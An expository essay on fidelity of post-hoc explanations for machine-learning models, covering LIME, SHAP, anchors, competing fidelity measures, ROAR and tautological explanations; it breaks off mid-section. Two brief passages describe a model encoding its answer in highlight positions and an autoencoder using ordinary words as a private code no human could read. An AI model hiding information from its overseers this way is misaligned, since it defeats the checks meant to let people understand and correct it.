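# Fidelity as a criterion for explanations of machine-learning models, and why it is not enough

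## Explanations added to a trained model, and what makes one good

An explanation of a machine-learning model has fidelity, also called faithfulness, when it is true to what the model does. The most accurate models are often too complicated for anyone to read directly, so developers run a separate procedure after training to explain the model's behaviour. The result, called a post-hoc explanation, can be wrong about the model. It can also be right but unhelpful, because it is too long to take in or holds for only a single case. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) therefore adds two criteria to fidelity, which are simplicity (how little a reader has to take in to grasp the explanation) and broadness (how wide a range of cases it holds for).

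A critic of fidelity may object that a particular formula for scoring it is poor, which a better formula would fix. A critic may also object that a reader may learn nothing from an explanation with perfect fidelity, however well fidelity is scored.

### A known formula and an unknown behaviour

A trained model is a function that takes an input x, such as the facts on a loan application, and returns an output f(x), such as a decision or a probability of default. Training sets the numbers inside the function so that its outputs fit past examples. Afterwards the developer has the whole formula and can compute f(x) for any x.

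The developer may still lack understanding in the sense used by Ylikoski (2009) in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, which is the ability to infer what would happen if things were different. Anyone can see from a three-term formula which way the output moves when income rises, but nobody can see this from an equally exact formula with millions of numbers feeding into one another. Running the model on every possible input doesn't solve the problem either. Thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion inputs, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observe in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a full list of inputs and outputs may be infeasible for complex tasks.

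In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that people need a simpler "explanation model" to understand a complex one. They define an explanation model as any interpretable approximation of the original. Fidelity becomes a problem because an approximation can differ from the model it explains.

### The forms an explanation can take

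To compare them, suppose a lender's model approves applicants who have both a steady job and a clean repayment record (output 1) and refuses all others (output 0). Suppose also that half of all applicants have a steady job, half have a clean record, and the two are independent.

A surrogate is a simple model that someone fits to imitate the complex one and then reads as its explanation. It can imitate the whole model, or only the model's behaviour near one input, in which case it gives a local explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used local surrogate called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For a text classifier it works like this:

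1. Describe the text by the words present in it.
2. Perturb it: make many copies, each with a random selection of the words deleted.
3. Query the model on every copy z and record the output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model g that uses at most K words, choosing its coefficients to make the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

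The reader gets K words, each with a positive or negative number. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a list of patches can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the model responds to the tint of the whole picture. They also note that if the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

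LIME's output is also a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its importance to a prediction. Gradient methods produce attributions more directly, using the slope of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. One variant multiplies the slope by the feature's value. Another, integrated gradients, adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to the real one. These methods need access to the model's internals and a formula smooth enough to have slopes. The toy lender's model does not have such a formula.

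SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, divides the difference between the model's average output and its output for this input among the features. For an approved applicant, the expected output is 1/4 before any feature is known. Learning about the steady job raises it to 1/2, a gain of 1/4, and the clean record then raises it to 1, a gain of 1/2. In the opposite order, the gains swap. SHAP averages over the orders, so each feature gets 3/8, and 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 equals the output of 1. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive attributions meets three conditions: the attributions sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

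An anchor is an if-then rule that applies to the explained input and to other inputs for which the model usually makes the same prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call such rules local "sufficient" conditions. "If the repayment record is not clean, the model refuses" is an anchor for many of the lender's refusals. Its coverage, the share of all cases that meet the rule's condition, is one half. Its precision, the share of those cases that get the same prediction, is 100%.

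Other methods explain a prediction with examples. A counterfactual example is a similar input that gets a different prediction. For a refused applicant with a steady job, it could be the same applicant with a clean record, whom the model would approve. A prototype is a representative input that gets the same prediction, such as a typical approved applicant used to explain another approval.

### Fidelity, accuracy and plausibility

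Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, which can mean either its outputs or its reasoning. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, defines fidelity as how well the explanation approximates the model's predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's reasoning, and reserve "fidelity" for how well a surrogate mimics the model's decisions. A surrogate can match a model's predictions without matching its reasoning, because two models may rely on different features and still predict nearly the same things. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for the same property. That convention is easier, provided one says which meaning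 is intended when the difference matters.

Ribeiro and colleagues require LIME's explanations to be faithful only locally, meaning that they agree with the model near the input being explained. A feature that matters a great deal there may matter little elsewhere, and vice versa. They add that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is the complete description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree.

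An explanation can be correct without being complete. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, lists correctness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth") as separate properties. For example, "The lender's model never approves anyone without a steady job" is entirely correct but leaves out repayment records. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) applies this distinction to design, where an explanation can show less algorithmic detail to become easier to follow, giving up completeness but not fidelity. This works for a rule like the lender's, but less well for LIME, whose straight line misstates a curved model as well as leaving things out.

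Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the model, so it also differs from accuracy, which measures how closely the model's predictions match the world. If a model is right 60% of the time, a surrogate that always agrees with it has perfect fidelity and is also right 60% of the time. Even an accurate model's explanation may not look sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on texts held back from training. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A faithful explanation of this classifier has to look silly because the classifier relies on irrelevant words.

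Someone who judged that explanation by how reasonable it sounded would have rejected it and not discovered that the classifier was untrustworthy. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness. Their example is a system that learns to write explanations from ones that people wrote. It tends to produce explanations that people find persuasive, but nothing ensures that they describe how the model actually works. They imagine a judge reading a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

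A reader's sense of having understood an explanation is weak evidence that they have. Ylikoski reports experiments in which the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and then to explain in detail how the devices worked. After trying to explain them, people rated their understanding much lower.

### Where simplicity and broadness come from

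The other two criteria, simplicity and breadth, come from the study of explanation in general. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo's 2016 review of the psychological evidence, reports that children and adults favour simple and broad explanations, a preference that helps them find general patterns but sometimes leads them into error. Both terms need defining. An explanation might be simple because it mentions few things, mentions few kinds of thing, or has a short description. It might be broad because it accounts for many observations, or for fewer but more varied ones.

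*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a precursor of the anchors paper, asks whether people can predict a model's behaviour and arrives at three similar criteria: coverage (how often people think they can predict it), precision (how accurate they are when they try) and effort. Coverage is close to broadness, and effort corresponds to simplicity, since simpler explanations take less effort to understand. Precision is close to fidelity but not the same, because a person can misread a faithful explanation.

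In 2010, the philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski divided "explanatory power" more finely, arguing that the term lumps together five dimensions that often conflict. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez adopted four of these dimensions but changed their meaning somewhat.

| Dimension | For the two philosophers | For Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitivity | The explanation survives changes in background conditions | It is robust to unimportant details |
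| Precision | It picks out sharply the fact that needs explaining | Not on their list |
| Factual accuracy | It is close to the facts, with little idealisation | It is detailed; sorting a feature's values into bands makes it less so |
| Degree of integration | It connects with a wider body of knowledge | It applies generally |
| Cognitive salience | People can follow and use it easily | People can grasp it easily |

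Cognitive salience is roughly simplicity, and degree of integration, on the second reading, is broadness. Factual accuracy here means level of detail, which is different from fidelity. "Income between 30,000 and 40,000" is less detailed than the exact figure but may be perfectly true to the model. The missing dimension, precision, is about how specific the question is. Why the model gave this applicant a risk of 0.83 and not 0.80 is a more precise question than why it refused the applicant. This kind of precision is unrelated to the precision of an anchor.

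Fidelity is not among the five because, according to Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, Lombrozo and the two philosophers assume that the explanations they compare are true, since there would be no point in weighing the merits of a false one. This slightly oversimplifies, because factual accuracy already lets truth come in degrees. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, later made the division explicit by distinguishing a "factive" dimension, which concerns how explanations relate to reality, from a "pragmatic" one, which concerns how they relate to the people who use them.

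The assumption fails in machine learning. A scientist defends a proposed explanation with evidence, but LIME produces one for every input, even where a linear function fits the model poorly. Without fidelity, the other two criteria are also easy to satisfy, since "The model approves everybody" is about as short and general as an explanation can be, even when it is false.

### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

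Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how much they involve people. Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation in real use. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* gives the example of software that marks fractures on X-rays, where radiologists would test the software itself. A good baseline is how much an explanation written by a human expert would help.

Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change in an input to get a different output. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, and their success rate measures simulatability.

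Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula instead of people. It might, for instance, count the levels of a decision tree, on the assumption that shallow trees are easier to follow. This kind of evaluation costs little to run, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the formula tracks something people care about. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose functionally-grounded measures for all three of their criteria. They offer these measures as a way to choose a few explanations worth testing on people, not as a replacement for that testing.

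Of the three, real use is the best test of an explanation's usefulness, but not of its fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when the prediction is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

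## How fidelity is measured and why the measures disagree

People can't tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers test it against the model. They work out what the explanation implies about the model's outputs on other inputs, run the model on those inputs, and check whether the outputs match. There are many ways to do this, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes them as "inequivalent". Two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

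A small model is enough to show how. It has three features, each either 0 or 1, and computes the score

s = 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3

where max(x1, x2) is the larger of the two values. Features x1 and x2 are substitutes: either one contributes 0.6, and having both adds nothing. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), which scores 1. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Where a measure needs a yes-or-no prediction, the model's answer is yes when s is at least 0.5.

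### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

The natural test of a surrogate is to run it alongside the model. If both output labels, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the labels match. If both output numbers, a common choice is

R² = 1 − Σ(s(z) − g(z))² / Σ(s(z) − s̄)²

where g is the surrogate, s̄ is the model's average score, and the sums run over a set of test inputs z. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a surrogate that always outputs the average gets 0.

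These two versions can conflict even for the small model. Over all eight possible inputs, the best linear surrogate is 0.15 + 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.4·x3, with an R² of 0.79, but it gives the same yes or no as the model on only five. The surrogate 0.2 + 0.6·max(x1, x2), which ignores x3, has a lower R² of 0.63 but matches the model's answer every time. The linear surrogate is therefore the better choice only for someone who needs the model's scores rather than its decisions.

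Both versions use only the models' outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of test to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption doesn't always hold. They also note that many explanations, such as highlighted words, can't be run as models. For those, researchers can use forward simulation or measures that change the input.

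### Predicting the effect of a change

An attribution can be read as a forecast of how far the score will fall if the input changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, score the forecast with a quantity they call infidelity:

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change to the input, so that x − I is the changed input. The predicted drop, I·φ, is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution. The actual drop is s(x) − s(x − I), and E is the average over the random changes. Zero is the best possible value.

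The measured fidelity depends on which changes the evaluator tries. For example, two possible attributions for the small model are A = (0.6, 0, 0.4) and B = (0, 0, 0.4).

| Change | Actual drop | Drop predicted by A | Drop predicted by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove x1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Remove x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove x3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Remove all three | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, A has an infidelity of 0.36/3 = 0.12 and B has 0. If the evaluator removes all three at once, A has 0 and B has 0.36. Both calculations are correct. B correctly shows that removing x1 alone, or x2 alone, does not change the score. A accounts for the whole score, but it gives x1 all the credit for something x2 could also have supplied.

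Yeh and colleagues proved that several established methods are each optimal for some choice of I. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single features. Occlusion, which records the drop for each feature and would produce B here, is optimal when one feature is set to zero at a time. The Shapley value, the quantity behind SHAP, is optimal for a particular random choice of feature sets and would be (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) here. Yeh and colleagues present this result as a way to unify the methods and design new ones. It also means that a developer who is free to choose I can determine which method scores best.

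### Removing features and keeping them

Some explanations just pick out part of the input, such as a few words of a text, as the reason for the prediction. Researchers call the selected part a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, proposed two measures for a rationale R:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

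An explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the score should fall when the reason for it is removed, and low sufficiency, because the reason alone should support the prediction.

In the small model, keeping only x1 leaves a score of 0.6, and keeping only x3 leaves 0.4. The rationale {x1} therefore has a sufficiency of 0.4 and {x3} has 0.6, so {x1} is better on this measure, where lower is better. But removing x1 leaves the score at 1, because x2 replaces it, while removing x3 lowers the score to 0.6. Comprehensiveness, where higher is better, is therefore 0 for {x1} and 0.4 for {x3}, which reverses the ranking.

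ERASER's own results contain the same kind of reversal. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by gradients, by LIME and by attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that control how much each word feeds into later computations. Gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets but worse on sufficiency in five of them, though only by 0.015 at most. The measures don't always disagree, since LIME came first on both in six datasets. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.212, while attention's was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random rankings.

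An attribution ranks all the features, so using these measures requires a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Deletion curves extend the idea by removing features in order of importance and tracking the score as it falls. One summary of the curve is the average drop,

(1/(L+1)) · Σ [s(x) − s(x without its top k features)], for k from 0 to L

where L is the number of removal steps. An insertion curve runs the other way, from an empty or blurred input, and a good ranking makes the score rise quickly.

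Attribution A ranks x1 first, then x3, then x2. Removing the features in that order gives scores of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0, an average drop of 0.35. Attribution B ranks x3 first, and its scores are 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, an average drop of 0.45, so B does better on deletion. On insertion, A's scores are 0, 0.6, 1 and 1, compared with 0, 0.4, 1 and 1 for B, so A does better.

Both curves are still in everyday use. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve to get a single number. With areas computed as average scores, A gets 0 and B gets 0.05, so the curve on which they differ more determines the ranking. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text at a time and counts how often the predicted label flips, instead of measuring how far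 the probability moves. A and B would tie on deletion by this measure, because the small model's answer changes only at the last step for both.

### Explanations read as rules

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, don't remove anything. They treat an explanation as a property of the input and look at other real inputs. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Two probabilities then matter, where f is the predicted label and e the explanation:

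consistency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ receives the same explanation as x)

sufficiency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is true of x′)

Consistency covers the photographs whose explanation is also "contains a zebra". Sufficiency covers every photograph with a zebra in it, including one whose explanation is "contains a baobab tree". This sufficiency is different from DeYoung and colleagues' measure of the same name. For an anchor, it equals the rule's precision. If all eight inputs to the small model are equally likely, the rule "x1 = 1" has a sufficiency of 100%, because every input that satisfies it gets a yes, and the rule "x3 = 1" has a sufficiency of 75%.

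Dasgupta and colleagues proved that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its attributions add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical attributions must have identical outputs. LIME doesn't guarantee this. Perfect consistency is a weak requirement, though, since an explanation that only repeated the output would meet it. Sufficiency is stricter, but it is hard to apply to attributions because they don't specify which other inputs they cover.

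Both probabilities depend on which inputs the model will receive. An explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia, so evaluators may have to measure fidelity again whenever the model is used in a new place. A sample of cases can show whether explanations are faithful only if the same explanations recur across inputs.

### Why the measures can reverse one another

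The conflicts in the small model come mostly from the overlap between x1 and x2. If each feature instead added its own fixed amount to the score, removing a rationale would lower the score by what its features contribute, and keeping only the rationale would lower it by what the other features contribute. The two drops would always add up to the same total, so the rationale with the highest comprehensiveness would also have the lowest sufficiency. An attribution that listed the contributions would have zero infidelity for any pattern of removals. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that removal tests assume this kind of independence, which complex models don't have.

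Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are all rank-non-equivalent to one another, using one four-feature model and three attributions, each of which ranks first on a different measure. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's score, so the reversals don't depend on a strange choice of function.

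They then rewrite eight measures in a common form with three parts: the inputs to compare, the rule for assessing each comparison, and the way to aggregate the assessments. Six of the eight look like this:

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x with randomly changed copies | Predicted drop should be close to the actual drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | x with copies that lack a random set of features | Summed attributions should rise and fall with the actual drop | Correlation |
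| Comprehensiveness | x with x minus the rationale | Drop should be large | Single comparison |
| Deletion curve | x with copies that lack the top features | Drop should be large | Average |
| Sufficiency | x with the rationale alone | Drop should be small | Single comparison |
| Insertion curve | Copies that have only the top features | Score should be high | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the disagreement. Researchers might have rival concepts of fidelity. They might share a concept and a precise target, with their measures differing only through measurement error. Or they might share a general requirement that each measure makes precise in its own way. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third explanation. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a rationale or a list of attributions isn't a definite statement that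 can be checked for accuracy. A reader can take {x1} to mean that x1 is enough for a high score, which is true, or that the score depends on having x1, which is false. On this view, evaluators should ask which version of fidelity fits the explanation's use instead of looking for the correct formula. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise concludes that no single metric is sufficient across tasks.

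Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give an earlier version of this idea in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, where they call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They consider a model in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor sees only those words. Researchers usually count the highlights as faithful by construction, and DeYoung and colleagues didn't compute faithfulness scores for such models. But the selector could settle on an answer first and then encode it in the position of the highlights, so that the words play no part. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. On news articles in four topics, it recovered the model's prediction 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, but the usual definition doesn't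 rule it out. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that an explanation should be faithful to the process that people will take it to describe. Shanklin and colleagues also use other considerations to complete the definition, including legal rules and the purpose of the explanation.

I think their diagnosis is right for the measures in the table, but it is less general than the framework makes it look. The framework admits only measures that compare the model's outputs on different inputs, so those measures were bound to share a standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks fidelity concerns the model's internal reasoning has a different concept of fidelity, and specifying what the explanation is for wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

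### Credit-denial notices in the United States

In the US, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the law requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The law thus requires fidelity but prescribes no formula for it, so the lender has to choose one.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The procedure takes the gap between the applicant's score and the score of an approved reference profile, and divides it among the factors by averaging over orders of the factors, as SHAP does. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. They show that the procedure ranks notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would, and ask whether the setting justifies its choice of comparisons.

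The bank's researchers illustrate the procedure with a reference profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the line between approval and refusal, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and should help the applicant see where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

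Factors that act together are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

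Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. The same problem arises with x1 and x2 in the small model. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and don't examine the procedure's assessment or aggregation rules. The lender can use their framework to identify which choices need a defence, but the framework doesn't always provide one.

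### Inputs unlike anything in training

Even if everyone agreed on the comparisons, removing features would cause another problem. A photograph with thousands of pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the score falls, the cause may be that important information was lost or just that the picture is unusual.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a classifier's accuracy. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers on photographs altered the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures had survived, so most of the first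 classifier's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar inputs.

The evaluator also has to choose a replacement for each removed pixel, such as black, grey, noise or a blur. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, where features contribute independently. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so methods that multiply the two, such as gradient times input, are optimal. Adding noise instead changes the output by the weight times the noise, so plain gradients become optimal.

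Insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 replacements, but Picard and colleagues distrust that stability. Insertion starts from a picture made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of the score accumulates while the picture is still highly unnatural, so a method can score well by quickly making the picture look natural. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the picture natural. With most of them, the classifier still predicted a class with high confidence when the whole picture had been replaced. They designed a replacement fitted to each model, which reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

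### Retraining the model, and what that tests

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was to make the damaged pictures familiar. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 10% or 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the damaged training pictures.
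4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures, and average over five training runs.

The better the attribution method, the more accuracy should fall when the features it ranks highest are removed. Hooker and colleagues first checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Accuracy still dropped early when they didn't retrain the model, which made the ranking look good, but when they did retrain it, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. In tests on photographs, three basic methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better.

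One objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model, not the model being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR more as an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose two features always agree in the data and the original model uses only one of them. An attribution that names that feature is correct. But when ROAR removes the feature, the retrained model can learn from the other one and accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR would give a faithful explanation a bad score.

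Hooker and colleagues concede that the new model differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original too. They add that testing several levels of removal should expose redundancy, because accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. These arguments work better for comparing a method with random guessing than for establishing what one particular model relied on. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues.

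Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring finished attribution maps usually improved their ROAR scores. Blurring uses neither the model nor the picture, so it can't add information about how the model works. One kind of blur improved the score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. On ROAD, a variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults, the figures were 76 and 78. These counts show only the direction of each change, and some of the changes were small.

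The likely reason is that blurred maps mark solid patches for removal, and removing patches destroys more of a picture than removing scattered dots. Song and colleagues tested this by removing pixels without reference to any model. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after they deleted half the pixels at random, but 28% after they deleted one random rectangle of the same area. They also proved that a map with no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one with full information. A good ROAR score on its own is therefore weak evidence of fidelity.

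### Tests of the measures themselves

If a fidelity measure works the same way as an explanation method, the method will score well for that reason alone. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, which compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. One of their two fidelity measures, Faithfulness Estimate, also changes features and checks whether the output changes as the attributions suggest. Its scores range from −1 to 1. The other, Selectivity, removes features in order of importance, and lower values are better.

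For models with an F1 score (a measure of predictive accuracy) between 70% and 75%, on cases that every model got right, the averages were:

| Method | Faithfulness Estimate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 |
| SHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 |

One measure shows a huge gap between the methods, while the other shows almost none. Pereira and colleagues attribute feature ablation's near-perfect results to the logic it shares with Faithfulness Estimate, and consider Selectivity a fairer comparison. Similarly, attribution B in the small model has zero infidelity when measured with single removals because occlusion uses single removals to produce it.

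A cleaner test needs a model whose correct explanation is already known. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) used decision trees, which show exactly how they reach each prediction, and applied four fidelity measures to the trees' own explanations. These explanations are faithful by design, so a sound measure should give them the highest scores, and lower scores indicate a fault in the measure. The study concluded that the measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", as quoted by Shanklin and colleagues.

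## Faithful explanations that do not help the reader

Even if researchers solved these measurement problems and could certify that an explanation was perfectly faithful to the model, a reader might learn nothing from it, or might learn something that is false outside the model.

### Repeating the prediction

A refused applicant asks the lender why and is told, "because the model's output for you was 'refuse'". The answer is true, but it only repeats the decision. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call an explanation that only returns the prediction tautological, and describe it as perfectly faithful but useless.

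An explanation that only restates the model's decision can get a perfect score on some fidelity measures. "The model refuses this applicant" passes even sufficiency, the stricter of Dasgupta and colleagues' two tests, because it is true only of applicants whom the model refuses. Removal tests have a similar weakness, since they can reward an explanation that repeats the input. For the model s = 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), a rationale made up of all three features gets the best possible scores on two removal measures, 0 for sufficiency and 1 for comprehensiveness. The reader learns from it only that the prediction depended on the input.

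Scoring explanations on simplicity and broadness as well as fidelity doesn't obviously help. The toy lender refuses three-quarters of applicants. The rule "if the model refuses, the model refuses" is short, covers everyone refused and has 100% precision, whereas the anchor about repayment records that aren't clean covers only half of all applicants. The anchor is still better, because a reader can check someone's repayment record without running the model. But the tautology will score higher on broadness unless the score requires a condition that a reader can check in this way.

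Another way to exclude the tautology is to build usefulness into the definition of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if reading it makes people better at predicting the model's outputs for similar cases. In the test, an observer sees the model's answer, with and without the explanation, and predicts the model's output on a slightly different input. The tautology fails because the observer has already seen the answer. This definition is close to what most readers want from an explanation, but when an explanation scores low, it may be false, or it may be true but no use to this observer. A developer would fix those problems in different ways, so separate words for them are useful.

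### Listing every parameter

An explanation at the other extreme leaves nothing out. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that a developer can always give a "perfectly complete" explanation of a neural network by revealing all its parameters and mathematical operations. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations for each image. At one per second, reading the parameters would take about 19 months without a break, and following the operations for a single image would take more than 300 years.

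Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. By that standard, the list is complete for a computer, which can do the arithmetic, but it helps a person anticipate almost nothing.

Putting the same content into a friendlier format may not make it understandable. DeepRED converts neural networks into decision trees that are closely faithful to the network. People can normally follow decision trees, but Gilpin and colleagues note that these can be quite large. A short explanation can be unreadable too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component turns a model's internal activity into text and another reconstructs the activity from the text. In principle, the first component could use ordinary words as a private code, and the second could recover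 the activity perfectly from text that no human could understand.

A developer also can't replace the list with a pleasant summary. Gilpin and colleagues consider it "fundamentally unethical" to increase people's trust with a simplified description if those people can't understand its limitations. They want explanation methods to offer more detail to readers who ask for it.

### What an explanation rules out

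Most real explanations tell the reader something new about the model, such as a slope or a list of attributions, but don't describe it completely. The reader uses this information to guess what the model would do with other inputs. Günther and colleagues ask how much of that guessing the explanation supports.

Their framework starts from what the reader already knows. Let F be the set of all functions the model might be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The reader then learns the model's prediction f(x0) for one input x0, and afterwards its explanation. Each step can shrink the set:

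F_predict = all g in F with g(x0) = f(x0)

F_explain = all g in F_predict that have the same explanation at x0 as f

Some methods, such as anchors, allow several valid explanations of the same prediction. For these methods, F_explain contains every function in F_predict for which the given explanation would be valid.

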